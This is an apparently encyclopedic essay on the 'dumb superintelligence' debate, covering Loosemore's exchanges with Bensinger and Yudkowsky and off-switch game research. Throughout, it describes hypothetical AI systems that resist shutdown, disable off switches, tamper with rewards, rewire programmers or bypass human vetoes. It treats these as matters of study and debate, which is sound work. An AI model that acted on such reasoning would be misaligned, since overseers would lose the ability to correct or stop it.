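# "Dumb superintelligence": can a system be superhumanly capable and still act irrationally?

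## Where the idea of a "dumb superintelligence" comes from

"Dumb superintelligence" is a term from the debate over the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, used it for a kind of machine that he thought other people kept imagining but nobody could ever build. The machine could outwit the whole human race, yet it would interpret an order like "make humans happy" in a way that every human would immediately reject. Loosemore held that the idea makes no sense, and that a machine this confused would have gone visibly wrong long before it grew powerful. Many people who worry about catastrophic AI disagree, for several different reasons. Whether he is right affects how much anyone should trust an AI system on the basis of its sensible behavior so far.

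### Some vocabulary

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess.

A system's goal is the outcome its choices steer toward. Writers in this debate often picture the goal as a utility function, a formula U that gives every possible outcome a number. The system then picks the action that leads to the highest number on average, which is the action *a* that maximizes the sum of P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*) over all outcomes *s*, where P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* given action *a*. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting, usually over many steps, and adjusts each step to the results of the last.

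Engineers train a modern AI system instead of writing its rules by hand. They start with a neural network, a large web of simple units with adjustable numbers on the connections, and change those numbers gradually until the network gives the right outputs on many examples or its actions earn a reward. They test the system by observing what it does in situations they choose. After deployment, its release into real use, the system faces situations that depend on other people and chance.

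A language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that developers then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Most of the leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, and many run as agents. Neither side in the exchange that follows had such a system to examine, so both argued about machines that existed only in thought experiments. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) wrote that no AI system functioned at anything approaching a human level of competence.

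### The smiley faces

The older thought experiment began as a criticism of a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard suggested giving superintelligent machines hard-wired recognition of human facial expressions, voices and body language, so that signs of human happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had just done. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this would end badly. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), a draft chapter for a book that Oxford University Press published in 2008, he imagined engineers training a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, then wiring it into an AI as its measure of success. While the AI is weak, it has few ways to get smiles except by pleasing people, so it seems to work as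 intended. Later it learns to build things molecule by molecule and finds a much easier method. It fills the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces, each of which the network counts as a smile.

The problem comes from how a classifier learns. A network trained on labeled pictures learns a boundary between the "happy" ones and the rest. In a 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes at length, Yudkowsky imagined a million such pictures. If none of them shows a molecular smiley, the training doesn't determine how the network would classify one, and the simplest boundary that fits the data may well count it as "happy". He added that excluding the smileys would not solve the problem, because the AI would then turn the available matter into as many smiling human faces as it could.

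Hibbard had seen a draft of the chapter early and objected to it. Hibbard (2006) wrote to Yudkowsky on 5 June that the chapter had confused his idea with a different one and then explained how the different one failed. He had also moved beyond hard-wired recognition since 2001. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build recognition more accurate than a human's, and tiny smileys would certainly not fool it. In a second letter two days later, he asked Yudkowsky to make clear whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or of something else. People were still misunderstanding each other over that question nine years later. In a further letter, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky assumed the machine would succeed at intelligence in general but fail absurdly at one part of it.

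Others later quoted the version in Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk*, also from 2006. Hibbard wrote that Yudkowsky's story requires an AI that is "intelligent enough to control the galaxy" and yet unable to tell a smiley from a human face. He called the two assumptions obviously contradictory.

Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence would notice the difference between a molecular smiley and a human smile, and between the smile of someone with a badly burned face and the usual kind. But he argued that noticing these differences does not determine which of these its goal counts as a success. In a 2008 essay on the same example, he quoted Hibbard's letter to illustrate how people go wrong on the subject.

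### The dopamine drip

The second thought experiment uses an instruction instead of a classifier. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who writes about AI, wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. In a variant by Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, the machine finds it easier to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world that suits them as they are. Both drew the same moral as old stories about genies, who give you literally what you asked for. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued more generally that human values are complex and hard to specify, and imagined a "Golem Genie" with enormous power that follows its instructions to the letter.

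Loosemore replied to these stories in a 2012 essay, *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence*, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank. He argued that a machine that could not see the difference between maximising human pleasure and putting everyone on a drip would also fail to grasp most other subtle facts about the world, such as which end of a weapon to point at the enemy or what a million amps would do to its own circuits. He added that a machine that confused throughout its development would never have become powerful.

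Rob Bensinger replied to Loosemore in 2013 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. He argued that a superintelligence might understand its makers' intentions perfectly well and have no motive to act on them. Loosemore objected in the comments that he had never argued that an AI too dumb to understand an instruction to be friendly must be too dumb to be dangerous, which he called a very different line of argument.

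Loosemore explained that by "dumb superintelligence" he meant a strawman that other people had built. This machine is powerful enough to outwit the combined intelligence of the human race, yet stupid enough to think it can satisfy the goal "make humans happy" with an action that everyone on the planet is telling it to stop because it would not make them happy. He objected to the assumption that a machine could be wildly incoherent in one domain and coherent in all the others, including stopping humans from switching it off. Human literature is full of the contradictions in our notions of happiness. People want a say in the matter, they change their minds, and some do not want much happiness. Loosemore could not see why a machine that missed all this would pass every other test of subtlety, and he said that anyone who thought it would had the burden of proof.

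Loosemore also insisted that the AI in the story sincerely believes it is making people happy, which he said was how Muehlhauser had explained it to a radio audience. He treated an AI that was lying about its goal, or that had some other goal all along, as a separate topic.

Bensinger partly misread him. The comment makes a narrower point than the one Bensinger attacked. But the 2012 essay also says that dumb AIs "are not an existential threat", which a reader could understandably take for the slogan "too dumb to understand, too dumb to be dangerous".

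### The papers of 2014 and 2015

Loosemore then wrote up the argument in a 2014 paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The paper gave the scenarios the names they are now known by, the "Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip" and the "Smiley Tiling Berserker". He used "Gobbling Psychopath" for a third scenario, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's prediction that without special precautions an advanced AI would resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and seize resources.

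Loosemore traced all three to one picture of how an AI must work, which he called "Canonical Logical AI". Such a system stores explicit statements about the world, combines them by logical rules, and has a list of explicit goals and a utility function on top. He preferred what he called "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can, with the goals likewise spread through the whole system. He noted that nobody had ever built a human-level system of the logical type, whereas he counted the roughly seven billion living humans as examples of the other type. He objected that a logical system would have to know its own reasoning was fallible yet act as if it were infallible.

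Loosemore also made fun of Yudkowsky, who had agreed that it would be an extremely good idea for an AI to check its code against what the programmers intended, but worried that the AI might find it easier to rewire their brains until they were satisfied. In Loosemore's retelling, the AI consults the programmers about the smileys, is told "no", and decides to abduct them and make them say "yes". Loosemore asked why it did not consult them about the abduction as well.

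A longer version appeared on the IEET site in July 2014, and another, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, on LessWrong in 2015. Loosemore softened his claims slightly in the LessWrong version. What he had called a "glaring inconsistency" in 2014 became a "prima facie inconsistency". In the symposium paper, the AI spots the flaw in its own design and modifies itself to become safe, whereas in the 2015 version it becomes less unstable and "(probably) safer". He still concluded that AI researchers should loudly condemn these scenarios.

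### Two claims in one objection

Loosemore's objection contains two claims, and someone could accept either without the other.

One objection is that the concept contradicts itself, because a single machine cannot be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and also fail to notice, or not care about, a gigantic inconsistency in its own reasoning. This objection is about which traits can coexist in one mind, so if it is right, it applies however the machine came to exist.

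The other claim, the development argument, is that an irrational design would fail visibly during development and so never reach superhuman capability. If an AI ignores an inconvenient truth when it reaches for the dopamine, Loosemore saw no reason to think that this was the first time: "More likely, it spent its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt." It is then hard to see how it ever became superintelligent. The 2012 essay already included a short form of this argument. The 2014 symposium paper leaves it out, and the two longer versions put it back. Someone could accept that a dumb superintelligence involves no contradiction and still doubt that any real development process would produce one.

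Some readers suspected that Loosemore had simply redefined "superintelligence" to mean something smart enough not to make this mistake. This would be the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a generalization by redefining a term to exclude counterexamples. Loosemore replied that the charge fails wherever there are substantive grounds for saying that two different categories are involved, and he thought he had given such grounds.

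Others also found the scenarios silly. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker ridiculed the idea of an AI smart enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to cause havoc through basic misunderstandings. He found it equally odd to suppose that people talented enough to build such an AI would give it control of the world without testing it, which is close to the development argument. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, writing in the *New York Times* in 2019, doubted that a machine could surpass human intelligence in general and still lack the common sense that goes with it. The puzzle is also called the "singularity paradox", after the fear that superintelligent machines will be too dumb to have common sense.

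### The counterclaim about rare failures

Bensinger's reply concerns goals. Another reply concerns the frequency of failure, and it directly challenges the idea of a disgraceful childhood. A generally capable system might fail so rarely that no one would expect to see a failure in the number of tests they run, or it might fail only in conditions that its makers never tried. A machine with either flaw could have an excellent record during development.

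A contributor to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog imagined handing moral decisions to a machine that judges better than a human 99.99% of the time. Human judges are biased and get tired, but there are limits to how insane a balanced, intelligent person's wrong decision will be, and there may be no such limits on the machine's one bad decision in ten thousand.

People are often much more capable in some areas than in others. *The bullseye framework*, an essay against AI doom, cites Bobby Fischer, whose deranged conspiracy theories did not harm his chess, and treats "idiot savant" AIs as likely. The essay presents this as reassuring, arguing that a flawed AI will be especially flawed at things it wasn't built to do, such as conquering the planet. The counterargument is that companies have strong reasons to train AI systems in many of the skills conquest would require, including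 strategic planning, persuasion, cybersecurity and running large organisations.

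## Whether a superintelligence could knowingly pursue a mistaken goal

Loosemore thought that an AI able to outwit everyone on Earth could not install the dopamine drips if it understood that its makers never wanted them, because a mind that tolerated such an inconsistency would be too broken to be dangerous. Most of his critics thought it could install them without being inconsistent.

### The charge of contradiction

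Loosemore thought his opponents were assuming what he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". An AI that follows this doctrine cannot consider that its reasoning might be wrong, even when it meets evidence that its conclusion is unsound. Loosemore allowed that such a machine might attach probabilities to its conclusions, but once it has reached one, nothing it learns from the context can make it reconsider. He found this a strange thing to expect of future machines, since programmers routinely put sanity checks into real systems.

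He then listed what a machine as intelligent as its makers would know about itself. Many of its abstract concepts have blurry edges, so it could not be sure that something was an instance of "infelicity". New information can overturn its current beliefs. Its probabilities contain errors. Its engineers may revise the methods behind its reasoning, which could change its conclusions in unexpected ways. It also lacks the computing power to search every option, and where it stops searching can affect the answer.

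As a list of premises, the argument goes like this:

1. The system knows that its reasoning is fallible.
2. It has strong evidence that its plan comes from an error in its design.
3. It carries out the plan anyway, and so acts as if its reasoning were infallible.
4. No coherent, intelligent system could do this.

Premises 1 to 3 describe the machine in the stories. If premise 4 is also true, that machine cannot exist.

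Loosemore later gave a simpler example in the comments under his essay. A gardening robot has the goal of picking strawberries, and its planner concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The robot knows all about strawberries and can predict that it will deliver smears of charcoal to the kitchen, where people are already protesting. Loosemore said that if the robot has no safe mode and goes ahead, it acts as though it believed its planner was always right, even if nobody wrote that belief into it.

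Loosemore's argument requires the robot's behavior to express a belief that it is infallible. That would contradict its belief that it is fallible, and in classical logic anything can be derived from a contradiction. Loosemore warned that a reasoning system built on a contradiction will gradually fill up with nonsense. But using the flamethrower is an action, and an action cannot logically contradict a belief. A smoker can know what cigarettes do and light one anyway. The robot's behavior could also have some explanation other than a belief in its own infallibility.

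### Why Loosemore trusted a different design

Loosemore thought a swarm relaxation system would be much safer than Canonical Logical AI, because no single goal statement could misdirect the whole system.

Loosemore compared this way of choosing actions to human vision. When you look at a scene, thousands of small clues constrain what you can take it to be. These constraints are weak, so the brain can override any one of them if enough others disagree. It settles on the interpretation that satisfies as many as possible, and you notice anything that badly violates the pattern. A machine that chose its actions this way would detect that putting everyone on a dopamine drip conflicted with thousands of things it knew about people. Loosemore argued that most of those constraints would have to fail independently and at the same time for the plan to get through.

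If a thousand constraints each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, the chance that more than half fail together is less than one in 10^200. But the constraints may well share a source. If they all come from the same training data, or from the same mistaken idea of what people want, one error can distort hundreds of them at once, and the calculation no longer applies.

A critic in the comments raised a different objection, that all the constraints could work properly and the wrong ones could still outweigh the right ones. Some very intelligent people have argued for human extinction, or for sterilising people with unhealthy genes. They had heard the ethical objections but gave other considerations more weight. A visual scene also has a correct interpretation, which most of the clues support, whereas people disagree about what would be good for humanity. Loosemore repeated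 the vision example and told the critic to come back after learning how weak constraint systems work, which doesn't address that disagreement.

Today's language models are closer to swarm relaxation than to Canonical Logical AI. Their knowledge, and whatever goals they have, are spread across billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can find a line in them such as "maximise human happiness". Loosemore predicted that full swarm systems would be inherently stable, but he had no such system to test.

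### Understanding without motivation

In the 2013 reply *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, Bensinger considered why a superintelligent genie might get a wish wrong. The genie can't be too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, since then it wouldn't be superintelligent, and nobody built it to hate us. But Bensinger pointed out that it may understand what you meant and have no motive to do it. The reply's title became a slogan for this view.

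A superintelligence would know what people value, just as it would know the boiling point of water, but it would act on those values only if its goal referred to them. Bensinger argued that the makers set this goal much earlier, in a simple "seed" program, when neither they nor the program understand human values very well. By the time the system is clever enough to see what they got wrong, it judges every proposed change, including a correction to its goal, by the goal it already has. The makers could tell the seed to adopt a better goal once it understands ethics, but they would have to spell out in code what counts as better, and they could get that wrong too.

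A commenter on Loosemore's 2015 essay made the same point. Suppose the programmers want benevolence and write code to maximise a quantity, B001, but what people actually mean by benevolence is a different quantity, B002. The machine may work this out and be able to describe B002 better than any philosopher. The commenter asked why a machine built to maximise B001 would then rewrite itself to maximise B002.

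In the formula for a utility maximiser, the system's knowledge of its own fallibility affects P, the probabilities. If it suspects that it has misjudged how people will react or whether a machine will work, it can spread its probabilities more widely. But it has no reason to ask whether U, the utility function, is the right one. When the programmers protest, it treats their objection as a new fact about the world. Unless U gives some weight to their objections, this may only give the system a reason to keep them away from the off switch.

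Another commenter therefore suggested that Loosemore's doctrine was about the infallibility of goals. For example, the makers of a nanny AI might tell it to bring human brain chemistry as close as possible to a recorded sample. It might accept advice about how to do this, but remarks about true happiness or human rights would be irrelevant because they have nothing to do with brain chemistry. If its makers had instead told it to do whatever they say will make people happy, they could persuade it that it had misunderstood them, but they still couldn't persuade it to listen to the rest of humanity instead of them.

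This suggests a way to tell a wrong goal from an error of reasoning, at least in principle. If the system drops its plan when given every relevant fact and unlimited time to think, it had made an error of reasoning. Otherwise, it has a different goal from the one you wanted.

Human beings offer a partial analogy. In the LessWrong post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) quotes MIRI's 2017 research agenda on the point that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't suddenly decide that contraceptives are abhorrent. They understand the process that made them but don't adopt its "goal" as their own. Unlike evolution, an AI's programmers have real intentions and can object when the AI departs from them. The comparison therefore supports the possibility that an AI could understand what its makers intended without caring,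 but it is weak evidence of how likely this is in a machine that people train to listen to them.

Bensinger's side can thus accept premise 1, that the system knows it is fallible, but denies premise 3, that it must act as if its reasoning were infallible. The evidence in premise 2 shows that the makers erred by their own standards, not that the plan fails by the machine's standards, so the machine can ignore it without contradiction.

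### Loosemore's rejoinders

Loosemore replied that this was the standard argument and that his essay had already shown why it was incoherent. He was using "benevolence" in its ordinary sense, and he wanted to examine the gap between that meaning and the machine's code. He thought the commenter had simply assumed that an intelligent machine could accept this gap. He also denied that he was attributing human morality to the machine. He objected that, whatever its values, the machine kept pursuing a plan despite overwhelming evidence that the plan was a mistake.

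The reply still depends on what counts as a mistake. If the machine's goal is B001 and the plan maximises B001, the machine has no evidence of a mistake by its own standards. The strawberry example seems convincing partly because we know what strawberries are for and assume that the robot's goal includes edible fruit. If it does, using the flamethrower is plainly an error of reasoning, but if the goal only counts strawberries removed from the plant, the flamethrower might work very well.

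Loosemore also changed his account of what the machine believes. A commenter noticed two versions of the doctrine in his writing. In one, the machine does something dumb because it thinks the action is correct. In the other, it realises the action is dumb but has to do it anyway. Loosemore said he had always meant something close to the second version, which is hard to reconcile with his insistence in 2013 that the AI sincerely believes it is making people happy. The second version also makes his machine very similar to Bensinger's genie, which knows what people wanted and does something else. Loosemore and Bensinger then mostly disagree about whether such a machine deserves to be called intelligent.

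Critics accused Loosemore of a "no true Scotsman" fallacy for saying that no real superintelligence could ignore context so completely. He compared his claim to saying that no true sea slug could bite off a swimmer's leg. That doesn't redefine "sea slug", because sea slugs are tiny and their mouths are too soft to bite through bone. Loosemore thought he had equally good reasons for his claim about superintelligence, and he asked critics to argue about the mechanism.

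This is a fair reply to the accusation, but his argument is only as good as his account of the mechanism, and the two sides had different mechanisms in mind. Bensinger and his allies pictured a separate component that holds the goal, so new knowledge would not automatically reach it. Loosemore pictured a mind made of the same stuff throughout and asked what could keep a contradiction in one part from spreading to the rest. One commenter pointed out that each side's conclusion followed from an assumption it thought too obvious to mention.

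Loosemore also argued on practical grounds that the scenarios fail if they describe a machine without elementary safeguards, because they are supposed to show that an AI could go badly wrong even after its engineers had done their best. He compared a machine whose makers never tried to give it empathy to a bridge whose builders never tried to make it hold a person's weight. He thought a trivial change would stop the smiley scenario. The machine rewires its programmers' brains only because that is more efficient than obeying them, so its designers could make efficiency a low priority.

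Moving "efficiency" down a list of goals doesn't change how a utility maximiser scores plans. Its formula gives a higher score to a plan that produces more smiles, whether or not the system has been told to be efficient. A rule against acting without the programmers' approval might work better, but it would have to define approval in a way that excludes approval from programmers the system has rewired.

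Commenters also pressed Loosemore on the difference between a terminal goal, which a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which is a means to something else. A system has good reason to revise an instrumental goal that isn't working, but no similar reason to revise its terminal goal. Loosemore called the distinction pretty artificial and suggested making friendliness an instrumental goal, so that the machine could revise it when the evidence showed that it was misbehaving. When someone asked what the terminal goal should then be, he proposed a long, vague and generous statement about friendliness that included a warning against extremes. But he preferred to make no goal terminal and rely on a huge number of constraints. That is a reasonable ambition for a designer, but it doesn't show that a machine with a terminal goal would contradict itself.

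In the same discussion, Loosemore conceded that with certain kinds of planning mechanism "you absolutely would get the crazy (to us) behaviors" that his opponents described. He wasn't worried, because he expected any such machine to fail during development. But if the mechanism could exist and would behave this way, the charge of contradiction mostly becomes the development argument, a claim about which machines can grow powerful. Logic alone can't settle that claim without evidence about how machines develop.

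People who worry about rare failures can dispute premise 4. They can agree with Loosemore that the machine is acting irrationally but deny that one irrational act makes it incoherent in general. Coherence may be a matter of degree, as health is. Philosophers have a famous example of how much inconsistency a sensible person can tolerate.

### The preface paradox

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, noticed that some authors say in the preface that their book contains errors. This is sensible, because an author whose earlier books needed corrections has good grounds to expect mistakes in the new one. But the author also believes every sentence in the book, and so knowingly holds beliefs that cannot all be correct.

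Makinson's tentative solution was that each belief, including the one in the preface, is rational on its own, but the whole collection isn't. He acknowledged the unwelcome consequence that an author who wants a rational set of beliefs would have to change some of them. According to Jacquette (2008), in *Logic of the preface paradox*, people have often used the case to suggest that rationality has no immediate connection with avoiding inconsistency. Jacquette thought the preface's author could avoid the inconsistency by a simple method.

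Much of the strangeness disappears if we describe the author's beliefs as probabilities. Suppose a book makes 500 independent statements and the author is 99% sure of each. The probability that they are all true is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The author should therefore be very confident of each statement and almost certain that the book contains a mistake, and these beliefs don't contradict each other.

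A superintelligence could likewise know that some of its thousands of plans rest on errors and still have good reason to carry out each one, because it doesn't know which plans are mistaken. It can therefore know that it is fallible, as in premise 1, and still act confidently, as anyone must in order to act at all.

But Loosemore's premise 2 is more specific. His machine has strong evidence against this particular plan. It is like an author who receives many letters about a mistake on page 212, agrees with them, and reprints the page unchanged. The preface paradox does not excuse that author. The stakes also differ. A false sentence usually does little harm, whereas a plan that is 99% likely to be worth +1 and 1% likely to be worth −1,000 has an expected value of about −9. Any competent agent would stop and check, provided that its goal counts the disaster as a loss.

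### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model with one human and one robot to study when a machine would stop and check with a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It has a plan and moves first. It can carry out the plan immediately, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch.

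Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the plan is worth +1 to the human and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −2. If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2. If it waits and the human blocks the plan only when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to wait by comparing it with the best alternative:

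Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the value of the plan to the human, π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan of that value, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. In the example, Δ = 0.6 − max(−0.2, 0) = 0.6. The robot gains by waiting because the human's decision gives it information about U. The plan was probably good if the human lets it proceed, and the robot has avoided a mistake if the human presses the switch.

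The gain shrinks as the robot grows more confident. In the table, the payoffs stay at +1 and −2 while the robot's probability that the plan is good varies. In the last column, the human makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

| Probability that the plan is good | Act immediately | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
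| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

A robot that is certain what its plan is worth gains nothing by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide. If the human is slightly unreliable, the robot does worse by waiting, even if it is only 99% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general versions of these results. A robot that thinks the plan could be good or bad always has a positive incentive to leave the decision to a perfectly rational human. If it is certain what the plan is worth, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. They gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. There is little uncertainty about what the car should do, and nobody would want it to offer the toddler an off switch.

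In this game, the smiley machine is certain that smileys are what counts, and the humans block every plan to make more of them. It thinks they decide wrongly every time, so it gains nothing by waiting for their decision. It may be very unsure whether its rockets will fly, and it would take advice from an engineer who shared its goal, but it has no reason to give a veto to people who judge its plans by a different standard. Self-doubt will make it defer to them only if it also doubts its goal.

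This counts against premise 4. An agent can know that it is fallible, hear everyone's objections and go ahead, while still following the standard theory of rational choice. But the game also supports Loosemore's claim that nobody has to build a machine like that. A robot that treats the programmers' protests as evidence about its goal is also rational, and quite useful. Its designers have to make it uncertain about its goal, though, and by the right amount. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with too little uncertainty is hard to correct, while one with too much gets little done, and that this trade-off gets worse as the agent has more options.

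### Objections to the model

In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this an important limitation. If the robot has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, study people for a while, and then decide for itself.

MIRI developed a related worry into what it calls the problem of fully updated deference. Once a robot has learned everything it can by watching us, it has no further reason to defer to our judgment. If its makers left the right goal out of the set it chooses from, it will settle on a wrong one and ignore our corrections. Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color but isn't quite sure what that color is. The AI is uncertain about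 our preferences, but nothing we could tell it about colors would make it give up paperclips.

A robot that has correctly learned what we want no longer needs to defer to us, but designing a learning process that arrives at the right answer is a large part of the original problem. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which programmers' errors in the robot's model of possible rewards remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Adding doubt about its goal might therefore not fix Loosemore's machine, because the design error could be in the part that produces the doubt. Carey recommended looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that the programmers got one small, verified module right.

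*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an AI might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it would learn our actual preferences. The original argument resembles a well-known theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. That theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and update their beliefs in the standard way, so a machine that decides by some other rule might turn down free information.

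Humans also make mistakes and know less than the robot. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs it might have and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats human choices as signals from which the robot learns what people prefer. In this model too, when the human has limited rationality, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

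Earlier models assumed that the human knows everything the AI knows, which is unrealistic for a superintelligence. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. If an AI has checked an alarming plan and found it safe, but expects the human to block the plan out of ignorance, then even a helpful AI would have a reason to bypass the off switch. Better communication between the two never lowers their expected payoff, but Garber and colleagues found that a limited channel can make the AI defer less often than no channel at all.

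Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) examines the difficulty of designing a goal-directed agent that shuts down when someone presses an off button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. He proved three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they lose something by doing so. Loosemore could take this as another reason to avoid such agents, while his opponents could take it as a warning that companies may build them anyway.

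### What language models have changed

The machine in the original stories takes its instructions absurdly literally, but language models usually don't. If you ask one how to get your mother out of a burning building, it won't suggest an explosion that throws her clear of the walls. Loosemore expected a machine that could do difficult intellectual work to handle ordinary meaning too, and on this point he was largely right.

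Language models also weaken one step in Bensinger's argument. He assumed that the makers would have to set the machine's goal before it understood much about human values. Developers now shape a model's behavior after it has learned from human writing, so they can use concepts it already has. They still can't simply point to the right concept inside the network and make it the goal, but they are in a better position than someone who has to define kindness in code.

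People disagree about whether this should make us less worried. Barnett looked at GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and argued that people at MIRI should revise their views about a step between understanding human values and caring about them. That step is to produce an explicit function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones. He didn't claim that people at MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them. MIRI had often described producing such a function as hard. Nate Soares, for example, saw a fairly realistic picture of AI in *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Barnett pointed out that you can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. He thought that its judgment was close to an average person's and that later models would do better.

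Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood the argument. He said that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the difficulty was getting it to prefer those things. On his account, the complexity of human wishes matters because the makers have to get all of it into the machine's preferences, and the machine's ability to predict our answers doesn't do this for them. Barnett answered that his post had explicitly said he was not accusing anyone at MIRI of denying that a superintelligence would understand people.

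Other commenters tried to identify the point of disagreement. Human values may be complicated, but "ask the language model what is good" is a very short instruction, so the makers may not have much to specify. One person objected that "call a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is also short, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger is slower than a superintelligence and knows almost nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system and have access to all its information.

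The comparison with the phone call seems too dismissive, but a powerful system that consults a judge does have a reason to find plans that the judge will wrongly approve. The judge therefore has to be better when the system is more powerful.

Bensinger asked how skill with language would make a superintelligence safer in practice. Someone suggested making systems write out their reasoning in ordinary text so that people can read it, but Bensinger doubted that this solved a major part of the problem. Yudkowsky saw the central role of language models as a small reason for hope, and the reliance on deep learning as a much larger reason for pessimism, because nobody can see clearly what such networks are doing. One of the MIRI people whom Barnett quotes conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected machines to use language this well so early.

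The claim that language models understand our values but don't care about them also needs evidence. A commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Developers can reliably change a model's behavior, for example by making it flatter people less, which might mean they have some control over its motives. Others replied that we shouldn't say a system has motives when it only produces likely text. Observing good behavior in ordinary conversation probably can't settle this, since we would expect it on either account.

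Greater understanding may not remove the problem of control either. A machine that accepts correction and shutdown is usually called *corrigible*, and Soares and colleagues set out five criteria for corrigibility in 2015. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward cannot meet all five across a certain class of problems. In those problems, the agent can either shut down and earn nothing from then on, or tamper with its reward and get more than twice the normal maximum forever. The theorem doesn't depend on how well the agent understands its makers. Developers use rewards to train language models, but a model trained this way doesn't necessarily try to maximise reward, so it's unclear how far the result applies to language models.

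One of Barnett's critics granted that current models care about our preferences and the limits their developers set, but worried about whether they would still care in new situations, without picking up other goals, once people made them far more powerful. The critic would have been more optimistic if developers could make a model resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick it into breaking its rules, without extra filters on its inputs or outputs. A jailbroken model can often state the rule it has just broken. Loosemore could fairly object that no such model is a superintelligence, but it is a working system that understands what its makers want and sometimes does something else. Its developers can't always tell whether its goals or its reasoning are to blame.

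## Whether high intelligence requires reliable rationality

Loosemore's argument depends on the claim that no coherent, intelligent system could carry out a plan while holding strong evidence that the plan is a mistake. Suppose the makers have given the system exactly the right goal, so that going ahead would be a plain failure of reasoning. It then seems right that a machine that constantly made this error would not be coherent and intelligent. This is much less obvious for a machine that made it once in ten years, or only on one subject.

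### Kinds of irrationality

Beliefs are rational to the extent that they fit the evidence and one another. An action is rational if, given what the agent believes, it is a good way of getting what the agent wants. Either kind of rationality can occur without the other. Someone who believes on no evidence that the tap water is poisoned, and so buys bottled water, acts rationally on an irrational belief. Someone who knows what cigarettes do and cares more about staying healthy than about smoking, but smokes anyway, has a rational belief and acts irrationally.

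In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, a 1982 essay that also appears in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), the philosopher Donald Davidson argues that the puzzling cases of irrationality are those in which a person's own beliefs, aims and actions clash. A person can be rational and still be wrong, or want things that other people don't. You may think it crazy to climb Everest without oxygen, but a climber who has weighed the dangers and still wants to go isn't puzzling. Even trying to square the circle is sensible if you don't know that it can't be done.

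An irrational episode occurs when a system acts against its own evidence or goals even though it is able to see the mistake. A chess player who misses a trap thirty moves deep has only reached the limit of his ability. If he sees that a move loses his queen for nothing and plays it anyway, he has had an irrational episode.

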